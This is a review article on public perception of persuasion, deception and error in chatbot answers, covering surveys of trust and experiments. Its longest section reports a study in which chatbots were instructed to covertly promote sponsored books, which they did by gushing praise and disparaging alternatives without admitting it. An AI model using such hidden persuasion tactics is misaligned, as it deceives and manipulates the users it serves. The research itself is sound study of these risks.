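# How the public perceives persuasion, deception and error in generative AI outputs

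## How persuasion, manipulation, deception and error are told apart and measured

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to produce more of it. People ask chatbots about the news, their health, what to buy and how to vote. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT every week, and that most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance. Many of the answers are good, but some are wrong, and some carry the slant of a company or campaign that wrote the chatbot's instructions. The user normally sees only the finished text. Research on how the public perceives persuasion, deception and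 error in these answers is young, and its basic question is whether people notice them.

### Four things a user can miss

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them, including by giving good arguments. A chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website, for example, would be persuading a customer if it set out the flu vaccine's trial results and recommended the jab. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, for example through guilt, fear or false urgency. The chatbot would be manipulating the customer if it added that only a selfish daughter would visit her elderly father unvaccinated. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. The chain would be deceiving customers if it instructed the chatbot to tell them that nobody can get the vaccine free, knowing that pensioners can. An error is a false, outdated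 or wrongly sourced statement that nobody intended, such as last winter's opening hours given because nobody updated the page the chatbot drew on. When the error is an outright invention, such as a court case that never took place, people often call it a hallucination.

Researchers mostly make similar distinctions. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) separates "rationally persuasive" AI, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasoning, from "manipulative" AI, which exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) builds on that distinction and treats deception as a special case of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists guilt trips, peer pressure, emotional blackmail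 and "gaslighting" (making someone doubt their own judgment) among its examples.

These categories do not correspond neatly to true and false statements. The vaccine recommendation is persuasive and correct, while the remark about the selfish daughter contains no checkable fact. A speaker can also deceive with a true statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the example of Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", a present-tense statement meant to make listeners believe that there had never been one. Philosophers call this a palter. A speaker who passes on a mistake in good faith leaves the listener with a false belief, but many philosophers would not call that deception, because the traditional definition requires causing the false belief on purpose.

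The same chatbot statement, "The clinic closes at five", can be an error on one website and a deception on another, depending on the chatbot's instructions, which the customer cannot see. Experimenters can be sure which it is only when they write the instructions themselves, so studies of chatbot deception usually begin by telling a chatbot to mislead.

Some researchers count errors as deception. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 people about what they call ChatGPT's "banal" deceptive behaviour, a term that covers false or misleading output with no intention behind it. The most common complaints were over-simplified answers (53.64%) and outdated ones (42.27%). Outdated answers are errors, and over-simplified ones may not be errors at all. Reporting that most users catch ChatGPT deceiving them would therefore match the paper's vocabulary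 but mislead readers.

### Answers, effects and recognition

Studies in this field measure three different things, and headlines often confuse them. In an audit, evaluators ask chatbots a fixed set of questions and grade the answers, without involving ordinary users. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, did this with questions about the news. Randomised experiments use a comparison group to measure the persuasive effect, which is the change in belief or choice that a chatbot causes. Recognition studies measure whether users notice that an answer is persuasive, manipulative, deceptive or wrong. A newspaper that reports an audit's error rate as the share of users who are misinformed assumes that people ask those questions and believe the answers, but the auditors tested neither assumption.

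Jones and colleagues' experiments show that an AI assistant's accuracy can be a poor guide to its influence. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant before answering again. The researchers instructed some assistants to argue consistently for right answers and others to argue consistently for wrong ones. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two were equally persuasive. In an accuracy audit, the helpful assistant would have scored near 100% and the unhelpful one near zero. The questions were hard by design (students who tried them in advance averaged 47%, about what guessing gives), so participants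 had little knowledge of their own to rely on. The gap between the two assistants' influence might well be wider on familiar topics.

Being influenced by a chatbot and recognising its influence are also different things. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), e-book readers chose a book with help from a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote a randomly chosen fifth of the titles. Of these readers, 61.2% picked a promoted book, and only 22.3% reported any bias afterwards. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), where 1,500 British participants discussed a policy with a campaign's chatbot, people who got no warning tended to realise that it was trying to persuade them. They still moved towards its position by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale.

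### Reading an effect

Some readers would have picked a promoted book anyway, so the 61.2% alone does not measure the chatbot's effect. To find out how many, Salvi and colleagues gave another group an ordinary search page with promoted titles near the top, and 22.4% of that group picked one. The difference is 38.8 percentage points. In relative terms, the chatbot nearly tripled the rate. Both descriptions are correct, but the second sounds more dramatic and omits the starting rate.

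The subtraction is fair because the researchers assigned readers to groups at random. This spreads keen readers, sceptics and bargain hunters about evenly across the groups, so any large difference in results most likely comes from how the researchers treated each group.

Opinions have no natural unit and studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. For example, attitudes in a pilot for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study had an SD of 24.5 points on the 100-point scale. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided that an effect smaller than 3.7 points, or 0.15 SD (3.7 divided by 24.5), would count as practically nothing. For a political message, 0.03 SD is very small and 0.4 SD is large.

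They also preregistered that threshold, their hypotheses and their analysis plan, meaning they put them on record before collecting any data. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to search the results for a pattern and then present it as what they were looking for all along. It also makes failed predictions visible. Salvi and colleagues offered every reader a dollar in place of the chosen book. They had preregistered the prediction that readers who used a chatbot would keep the book more often than readers who used the search page, and the paper reports that they found no significant difference.

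### Asking people what they noticed

The simplest way to measure recognition is a rating scale. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants to rate their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agreement averaged 5.00 for being aware that the chatbot "was trying to persuade me", 2.80 for the statement that it "tried to manipulate me", and 1.85 for feeling deceived by it. All participants had talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them without disclosing it, but a third had read those instructions beforehand, which raises the averages. People evidently distinguish between the terms. However, an average of 5.00 doesn't directly show how many people noticed the persuasion, and someone who is suspicious of everything will choose 7 whatever the chatbot does.

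Asking people to identify the manipulated item is a stricter test, because the researchers know the right answer. Salvi and colleagues asked readers whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each reader's score was the share of the books they named that had actually been promoted, and readers who noticed no bias scored zero. The average score with the persuading chatbot was 17.9%, because only 22.3% of readers noticed a bias, and those readers were right about 80.1% of the books they named (0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179). A reader who named every book on display would have scored about 20%, which is above the average, because one book in five was promoted.

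Researchers usually measure how people perceive errors by asking them how accurate an answer seems. In the experiment for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated a chatbot's response from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues instead asked participants for the probability that an answer was correct. Probabilities are more useful here because researchers can compare them directly with the share of answers that were correct.

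### Hits and false alarms

Suppose three hypothetical users each review 20 chatbot answers, 5 of them wrong, and flag any they believe are wrong. Flagging a wrong answer counts as a hit, and flagging a right one counts as a false alarm, as does reporting manipulation where there was none.

| User | Wrong answers flagged (of 5) | Right answers flagged (of 15) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
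| Suspects everything | 5 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Trusts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Picks and chooses | 4 | 2 | 80% | 13% |

A survey that counted only caught errors would rank a user who suspects every answer first, even though that user flags right answers as often as wrong ones. A better measure subtracts the false-alarm rate (the share of right answers flagged) from the hit rate (the share of wrong answers flagged). This gives zero for the user who suspects everything, zero for the one who trusts everything and 67 percentage points for the one who flags selectively. Psychologists call this approach signal detection theory. It separates sensitivity, which is how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones, from the threshold at which they flag an answer. Much misinformation research, including *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, uses the labels differently, so that a "hit"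 means judging true information to be true and a "false alarm" means believing a falsehood.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 papers in which 194,438 people rated the accuracy of news items. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 SD, a large difference. They were also better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones, by 0.32 SD, so they erred more toward doubting true news than believing false news. A test using only false items would have missed this. How far the result applies to chatbots is uncertain, because false news is often sensational or slanted, which helps people spot it, whereas a chatbot's errors tend to have the same even tone as its correct answers.

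People can also perceive persuasion or remember AI labels that weren't there. Khon, Johnson and Hang (*Lay Theories of Manipulation*, 2020) report from five studies that consumers with a strong drive to make sense of their surroundings see persuasion both where it exists and where it doesn't. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw no "AI-generated" label later remembered one.

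### The calibration gap

Of the same 20 answers, 15 (75%) are right. The calibration gap is the difference between how accurate users think answers are and how accurate they are, so a user who gives these answers an average 90% chance of being right has a gap of 15 percentage points. A user with no idea which five are wrong can still get a gap of zero by giving every answer a 75% chance, so good calibration on average, like a perfect hit rate, doesn't show that a user can tell right answers from wrong ones.

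Errors can also cancel out in an average, as when someone is 20 points too sure about half the answers and 20 points too unsure about the rest. To avoid this, Steyvers and colleagues sort the ratings into bands and average the size of the difference between confidence and accuracy in each band, ignoring its direction. The term "calibration gap" comes from their paper, where it has a slightly different meaning. It compares how well users' confidence tracks accuracy with how well the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, does so.

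To test whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 to 60%, while the models' internal confidence scored 75 to 78%, so the explanations conveyed very little of the models' usable internal information about which answers were likely to be wrong. In a further experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling the answers apart. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers deliberately chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, which left accuracy at only 50 to 63%. The size of the overconfidence should therefore not be assumed to be the same in everyday use of current chatbots. The choice of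 questions is less likely to explain participants' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' internal confidence did much better on the same questions.

### Persuasion knowledge

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), a paper from consumer research, describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with later attempts to persuade them. Coping doesn't always mean resisting. A shopper who notices a sales pitch may discount it or may decide that the seller has a point. The theory is therefore broader than its usual summary, which is that people resist more once they recognise an attempt to persuade them.

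Eisend and Tarrahi (2021), in *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*, reviewed more than 25 years of studies and report that persuasion knowledge mostly increases coping with persuasion attempts and makes people judge marketers less favourably, though the findings vary considerably. Drawing on this literature, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect a notice on a chatbot to change people's response when it tells them something new about the persuader's intent. Almost everyone in their experiment knew that they were talking to an AI, with or without a label, but far fewer could have guessed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose.

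## What people say in surveys about errors and manipulation by AI

Opinion surveys cover far more people than experiments do, and they ask about everyday use rather than a task set by a researcher. But they record only what people say, and a small change in the question or in which people the pollster counts can make the same public look trusting or suspicious.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

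In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults whether they "ever use" a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49% said yes (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew then asked those users what they used chatbots for.

| Purpose | Share of chatbot users | Share of all US adults |
|---|---|---|
| To search for information | 86% | 42% |
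| To get medical advice | 42% | 20% |
| To get news | 27% | 13% |

The last column is about half the middle one because about half of adults use chatbots. Journalists sometimes confuse the two columns. A picture caption in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) gives 42% as the share of users who search for information, which is less than half the true share. Many people also read AI answers without opening a chatbot. 60% of adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% weren't sure.

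In June 2026, Pew again asked about health, this time surveying 3,488 US adults. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and a quarter used them to diagnose symptoms. The rise from 20% in February to 34% is probably due more to the change in questions than to four months of growth in use. A list of eight reasons gives people more chances to say yes, and someone who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test may not think of that as medical advice.

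Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 21% of US adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue. For 12%, the purpose was to find out how to vote, which chatbots sometimes get wrong. The figures come from a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September 2026, before the midterms, by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

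Using AI for news is also uncommon. For its *Digital News Report*, the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In that survey, 10% used chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source, according to the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Many more people use AI to look for other kinds of information. In the institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), for which YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025, 6% used AI for news every week and 24% used it to look for information.

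### How far people trust the answers

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 1,036 US adults conducted between 29 July and 10 August. The pollsters asked how confident people were that information from AI chatbots or AI search results "is reliable and factual". Just 9% were extremely or very confident, 41% were somewhat confident, and 49% were not very or not at all confident. It would be accurate to report either that few adults are very confident in information from AI or that half are at least somewhat confident.

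The change in distrust is easier to interpret than its level. The share of people giving one of the two least confident answers has fallen by 15 points in two years, from 64% in 2024, far more than sampling error would explain. Americans also doubt other sources of information. In the same survey, 16% thought that results from AI chat programs were always or often based on facts, compared with 18% for reporting from the media and 12% for each party's campaign messages.

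Worldwide, the Reuters Institute found that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Only about a tenth of the sample uses chatbots for news, so the 20% mainly reflects the opinions of people without that experience. Among users, 44% expressed trust, compared with 17% of non-users. This gap does not by itself show that using chatbots increases trust, because people who already trust them are more likely to start using them.

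British figures show how much question wording matters. In the *Digital News Report*, only 6% of people in the UK said they trusted AI answers, Press Gazette reports. But in BBC and Ipsos' *Trusted News*, an online survey of 2,000 people aged 16 to 75 in May 2025, just over a third of UK adults said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. The figures probably differ because people will trust a chatbot to shorten an article but not to tell them the news. Trust is unlikely to have collapsed in the year between the surveys, since chatbot use was growing.

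### Errors noticed, and confidence in spotting them

Survey questions about trust don't measure how often AI makes errors. Gottfried and colleagues asked users how often they use chatbots, how much they enjoy them and whether chatbots help keep them informed (58% said they do), but not how often an answer had turned out to be wrong. Kikuchi and colleagues asked people who used AI for health information whether it was helpful. 47% found it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful. But a wrong answer can seem very helpful, as when a chatbot assures a worried patient that a symptom is harmless. Zhan and colleagues' survey of complaints about ChatGPT came closer to counting errors, but its sample was too small to be nationally representative.

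Even a direct question would miss errors that people don't notice. Suppose one user receives ten wrong answers in a month, another receives two, and each notices one. Both would report one error. Fewer than a quarter of readers in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment noticed the promotion, so a pollster who didn't know about the chatbot's instructions could easily have concluded that most readers had used a neutral chatbot. False alarms raise the count, and a survey can't separate them from errors that people correctly identified.

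People who notice a mistake may not know who made it. BBC and Ipsos found that when people see errors in AI news summaries, they blame news providers as well as AI developers, even when the assistant introduced the error. Surveys may therefore record some complaints about chatbot errors as complaints about journalism.

In AP-NORC's summer survey, 20% of Americans said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and 42% said it was difficult. When asked about information in general, 37% said it was easy to know whether it is true, and 28% said it was difficult. Respondents included people who never use chatbots, who may have been guessing, so the figures don't measure the confidence of users alone.

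In the same survey, however, about 35% said it was easy to use AI to get reliable information in daily life. So at least 15% of adults find it easy to get reliable information from AI but don't find it easy to check that the information is accurate. Perhaps they rely on a chatbot's record with questions whose answers they already knew, or perhaps they mean that the answers come quickly and sound right. Experiments that compare people's trust with tested accuracy could show whether this confidence is deserved.

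### Whether people fear manipulation

Polls more often ask whether people are comfortable with AI in politics than whether they expect it to manipulate them. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults on 6–16 March, 63% said they would be not very or not at all comfortable using a chatbot to help them decide whom to vote for in the midterms. They might fear a hidden slant or a mistake, or think that voters should make up their own minds. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* reports that half of UK adults believe AI will worsen online disinformation. They may well be worried about people who use AI to spread falsehoods, and someone with that worry could still trust their own chatbot completely.

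*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,800 people in the UK in February 2026 and 1,800 in the US in March, recruited through the online research platform Prolific. Each participant named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to contact people. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact would come from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether its aim was to inform or to persuade. Participants rated the outreach on seven-point scales without talking to the campaigner or the chatbot.

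The measure closest to fear of manipulation was "perceived threat to freedom", the sense that the outreach puts pressure on a person's freedom to hold their own opinion. The table shows how many points each feature added to or subtracted from the average rating.

| Rating | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | Chatbot instead of human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
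| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

Respondents found an attempt to persuade about half a standard deviation (SD) more threatening than an attempt to inform. Replacing the human with a chatbot raised the sense of threat by only 0.11 SD in the US and 0.17 SD in the UK, but it reduced acceptability by about 0.4 SD in both countries. People seem to object to a campaigning chatbot mainly because they think it is improper, and less because they feel it threatens their independence. An analysis that the researchers had not preregistered also suggests this, since using a chatbot affected agreement that such outreach "is not how campaigns should operate" more than the intent to persuade did.

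Jungherr and Rauchfleisch preregistered a prediction that a persuading chatbot would provoke more hostility than people's objections to persuasion and to AI added together. They found no such effect in either country. In the UK, the combined reaction was smaller than the sum on four of the six outcomes, perhaps because people who already disliked the persuasion had less room to become more negative when it came from a chatbot.

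The chatbot also made no detectable difference to people's willingness to take part, although it lowered their opinion of the campaign behind it. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations responded somewhat more favourably to the chatbot on this question than others did. The study deliberately used opponents' campaigns on issues participants cared about, where suspicion should be high. Because participants read exactly what the outreach was for, their answers are a poor guide to how people would react to a chatbot that concealed its purpose.

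### Oneself and other people

Communication researchers use the term "third-person effect" for the belief that persuasion works better on other people than on oneself. The simplest way to test for it with chatbots is to ask each respondent how easily a chatbot could fool them and how easily it could fool most people, then compare the answers.

The large surveys make a looser version of this comparison, between AI's expected effects on society and on the respondent. In AP-NORC's summer 2026 survey, 52% expected AI to do more to hurt than help "society as a whole" over the next ten years, but only 26% expected this for "you personally". Pew's February survey found a narrower gap over twenty years, with 40% expecting a negative effect on society and 31% on themselves.

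This pattern isn't good evidence that people think they are harder to fool than others, though it is consistent with their feeling less vulnerable. The questions cover every kind of harm, including lost jobs, and a retired person may reasonably worry about other people's jobs without having one to lose. Most people can also be right to expect less harm to themselves than to society as a whole if the harm falls heavily on a minority.

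### Whether distrust leads to checking

People who say they distrust chatbots are much less likely to use them at all. The Reuters Institute found that people who trust chatbots are several times more likely to use them for news, and that trust and use are more closely linked for chatbots than for social media. When Pew asked non-users why they don't use chatbots, 45% said a major reason was that they don't trust them to be accurate, behind lack of interest (60%) and concern about personal information (54%).

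Trust and use are less closely linked among people who already use chatbots for news. If 44% of them trust the answers they get, the other 56% use chatbots without expressing trust. Some of these users may be neutral, and some may check the answers. The *Digital News Report* provides a partial test of whether they check, because it also includes data from 27 markets on how often people say they click through from a chatbot to the original news source.

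The published result, that 4% always or often click through, is a share of all respondents. Only 9% of respondents in those markets used chatbots for news, so the share among those users is about 44% (4% divided by 9%), or anywhere from 37% to 53% given the rounding in both numbers. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* contrasts the 44% of active users who trust AI news with "only 4 percent" who regularly click through, which makes the share of users who check look about a tenth as large as it is.

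Among people who click through from a chatbot, 51% said they did so to get more detail, the most common reason. But chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news or find out more about its source, so doubt does send some people to the original article. The Institute reports trust and clicking separately, so it is unclear whether the users who distrust chatbots are the ones who check.

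There is little sign in the British data that people who distrust AI answers are more likely to check the sources. Trust in AI answers is very low in the UK, at 6%. Yet 4% of people there use chatbots for news and 1% always or often click through, or about one user in four. That share is below the average for the 27 markets, although the percentages are so small that rounding could account for most of the difference. All these survey responses also depend on people's memory of their own habits, and the Reuters Institute warns that respondents may overstate behaviour that sounds responsible.

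## A shopping chatbot that promotes products without saying so

Pollsters can ask people whether a chatbot has ever steered them, but they can't check the answers. Salvi and colleagues could check them in their e-book experiment, because they wrote the chatbot's instructions, recorded every choice and questioned readers immediately afterwards.

### The bookshop

In January and February 2026, the researchers recruited 2,012 Americans through Prolific who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each reader picked one book to receive after the study from a catalogue of 5,495 well-rated Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Readers in the chatbot groups described what they wanted, and the chatbot fetched five matching books. The software labelled one of the five at random as "sponsored", though no publisher had paid. A sponsored book was therefore no better a match than the other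 four, and a reader who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time, again chosen at random: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3 235B or DeepSeek v3.2. Each of the five conditions had about 400 readers.

| Condition | What readers used | Chose a promoted book |
|---|---|---|
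| Search | A search page with promoted books at the top | 22.4% |
| Placement in chat | A chatbot that listed the promoted book first, with its ordinary catalogue description | 26.8% |
| Persuasion | A chatbot with instructions to push promoted books and never admit it | 61.2% |
| Persuasion with labels | A chatbot with instructions to push promoted books, plus a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
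| Hidden persuasion | A chatbot with instructions to push promoted books without arousing suspicion | 40.7% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The gap between the first two rows is 4.4 percentage points, small enough to be chance. The sales talk persuaded people with all five models.

The paper's main finding is that persuasion nearly tripled the 22.4% rate seen with search. That search rate is statistically indistinguishable from the 20% expected by chance, so putting promoted books at the top of the search page had hardly any effect. The finding comes close to comparing a sales pitch with no promotion at all. It doesn't show that chatbot advertising works three times as well as the search advertising that shops already sell, where advertisers try to match the product to the shopper.

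### How the chatbots sold the books

The researchers listed eleven sales tactics and had three newer models look for them in every book description from the chatbots. They counted a tactic only when all three models agreed, and the results closely matched the researchers' own coding of a sample.

In the main persuasion condition, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for promoted books 96 percentage points more often than for other books, and linked promoted books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. They gave other books caveats and warnings 55 points more often, and flat descriptions with no reason to read them 42 points more often. Demonstrably false praise, such as an invented award, was rare (3 points), so the deception lay mainly in presenting a sales pitch as impartial advice.

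Downplaying the alternatives predicted success better than praising the promoted book did. Readers were more likely to choose the promoted book when the model gave more caveats about the other books or described them in duller terms. The models chose their tactics during the conversation, so readers who prompted more of these tactics may also have been easier to persuade. If the link is causal, it would help explain why so few people noticed the promotion, since shoppers can recognize gushing praise as advertising more easily than a lukewarm description of another book.

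When the researchers told the models to avoid raising suspicion, the gap in caveats narrowed from 55 points to 38 and the gap in flat descriptions from 42 to 8. The second gap narrowed partly because the instructions asked for descriptions of similar length. Readers chose the promoted books less often than before, but still about twice as often as they would have by chance.

### The detection score, step by step

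After choosing, readers answered yes or no to the question "Did you notice any bias" in the assistant's recommendations. Those who said yes ticked the books it had seemed to favour, and their score was the share of ticked books that were promoted. Those who said no scored zero.

In the main persuasion condition, 90 of the 404 readers noticed a bias, and they scored 80.1% on average. The other 314 scored zero, which brought the overall average down to 17.9%.

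That is 82.1 points below a perfect score. Readers who noticed nothing account for 77.7 of those points, and readers who named the wrong books account for only 4.4. If all 90 readers who noticed something had named only promoted books, the score would have risen only to 22.3%.

| Condition | Noticed a bias | Share of named books that were promoted | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
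| Placement in chat | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The first two columns are more useful than the third. The score is an average of readers' percentages, not a share of readers, though Salvi and colleagues take the 35.1% to mean that nearly two in three readers failed to identify the promoted books. It is also lenient in one respect, because a reader who saw three promoted books and named only one still scores 100%. The 80.1% covers only the readers who noticed something without help. The other 314 would probably have scored lower if the survey had made them guess.

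The word "bias" may also have lowered the count, because a reader could notice that the chatbot favoured one book and regard that as normal for a shop assistant. The labelled condition suggests that something like this happened, since about 60% of those readers reported no bias even though they were shown a warning about promotion and the labels. Some may have missed both, but others presumably saw the labels and didn't think "bias" was the right word. The 22.3% is therefore a fair estimate of how many readers would complain of bias, but it may underestimate how many sensed a sales pitch.

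Even so, influence clearly outran recognition. At least 38.9% of readers (61.2% minus 22.3%) chose a promoted book without noticing any bias.

### Can the design show false alarms?

The comparison does not give a clear answer because every condition contained promoted books. A reader who reported bias on the search page was right in a sense, since the promoted titles were at the top.

The search group still gives a rough idea of how many people report bias whatever happens. Its 47 readers who reported a bias were right about 24.4% of the books they named, close to the 20% expected from naming books at random. Most of them had probably guessed, or had noticed something else, such as a preference for bestsellers. If the baseline is roughly 11.7%, persuasion raised the figure by only about 11 points, and hidden persuasion raised it by about 3, which could be chance.

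This subtraction probably removes too much. Among readers in the hidden condition who reported a bias, 68% of the books they named were in fact being promoted, so many of these readers had spotted the promotion. A sixth group, using the same chatbot with no promoted books, would have shown how often readers report a bias when nothing is being promoted.

A second kind of false alarm is naming a book that the chatbot hadn't promoted. The rate would be the number of unpromoted books that readers named divided by the number of unpromoted books they saw. The published results give only the share of named books that were promoted, but the underlying records should allow the calculation.

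### What the "Sponsored" label did

The share of people choosing a promoted book fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels and a warning. According to the paper's summary, labels "do not significantly reduce persuasion", but this doesn't mean that they have no effect. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The study was designed to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could easily have missed a 5-point reduction.

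The results also vary more between models than the average suggests. With four of the five models, readers chose promoted books less often when they saw labels, by 3 to 14 points. With GPT-5.2, they chose them 12 points more often. Leaving out GPT-5.2 would give an average reduction of about 10 points, but there is no good reason to leave it out. The difference it makes mostly shows how imprecise the estimate is, since each of these groups had only about 80 readers. The labelled and hidden conditions also ran about two weeks after the other three, so readers were not assigned at the same time to, for example, persuasion with labels or persuasion without them.

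The labels seem to have left most of the effect in place. Over half of the readers still took a promoted book, 33 points more than with search. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what a label is for. A reader who sees "Sponsored" and takes the book anyway because it sounds good has made an informed choice, at least about who is promoting it. But the label didn't indicate that the chatbot was also talking down the other four books.

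### A book or a dollar

To test whether readers valued the books they had been steered towards, the researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of their book. Of those who used the persuading chatbot, 37.6% kept the book, compared with 33.1% of those who used the search page, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of "genuine conviction", since people who had merely given in to pressure should have readily taken the money.

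Another explanation is that the promoted book may have been about as good as the rest, since all five matched the reader's request and came from lists of readers' favourites. A reader who is steered from one decent thriller to another loses little, and can be content with a choice that somebody else made.

The researchers then revealed the promotion, identified the promoted books and offered the same choice again. In the main persuasion condition, the share of readers keeping the book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. Of the roughly 152 readers who had kept their book, 26 now took the dollar, while 5 switched from the dollar to the book. The drop was about the same with hidden persuasion and with labels, but after search it was 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

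Some readers evidently minded, though about five in six of those who had kept a book still wanted it. It is harder to say how many felt wronged, because more than 60% had taken the dollar before the reveal and had no further way to show annoyance. An angry reader might also have kept the book, since returning it would punish no one. The survey asked about satisfaction but not about fairness or trust after the reveal.

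Readers in the labelled group already knew that the chatbot would promote books, yet they changed their minds about as often as readers who hadn't known. Perhaps learning that the study was about manipulation affected them differently from seeing a small one-word label beside a book cover.

Before the reveal, readers were happy with the chatbot. They rated their experience 4.16 out of 5 on average, both when it was persuading them and when it only listed promoted books first, compared with 3.85 for the search page. A shop would not have detected the problem by monitoring customer satisfaction.

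### One free book

The stakes were low, because participants spent none of their own money and a poor choice would waste a few evenings at most. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up, which removed the obvious defence against a one-sided description. Someone buying a laptop or a pension would probably compare prices and read reviews elsewhere. On the other hand, a real advertiser would target people likely to want the product, which might make the promotion more persuasive than it was with books picked at random.

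The effect over many sessions is also hard to predict. A regular customer might grow to trust the assistant, or might notice that its replies always sound enthusiastic about something. The participants were also unusual, because about three quarters of them used AI assistants at least a few times a week.

In the main persuasion and hidden persuasion conditions, the researchers told the models, accurately, that participants had agreed to be deceived and would learn the truth afterwards. A shop copying the experiment couldn't honestly tell a model this, and some models might be less likely to hide a promotion without it.

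### Adverts woven into ordinary answers

In an earlier experiment that was closer to everyday chatbot use, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024, *GenAI Advertising*) built a ChatGPT lookalike that worked product mentions into its replies. The system inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic, and prompted the model to mention it. For example, a request for a diet plan might produce a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app.

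The researchers told 179 American participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants used it for about half an hour to write stories, meal plans, cover letters and whatever else they liked. A third used a chatbot without adverts, a third saw unlabelled adverts, and a third saw adverts with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. Half of each group used GPT-4o and the other half used the weaker GPT-3.5, leaving only 28 to 31 people in each combination.

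In the four groups with adverts, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the answers look better sourced. That may be why GPT-4o with unlabelled adverts got the highest ratings for credibility and helpfulness.

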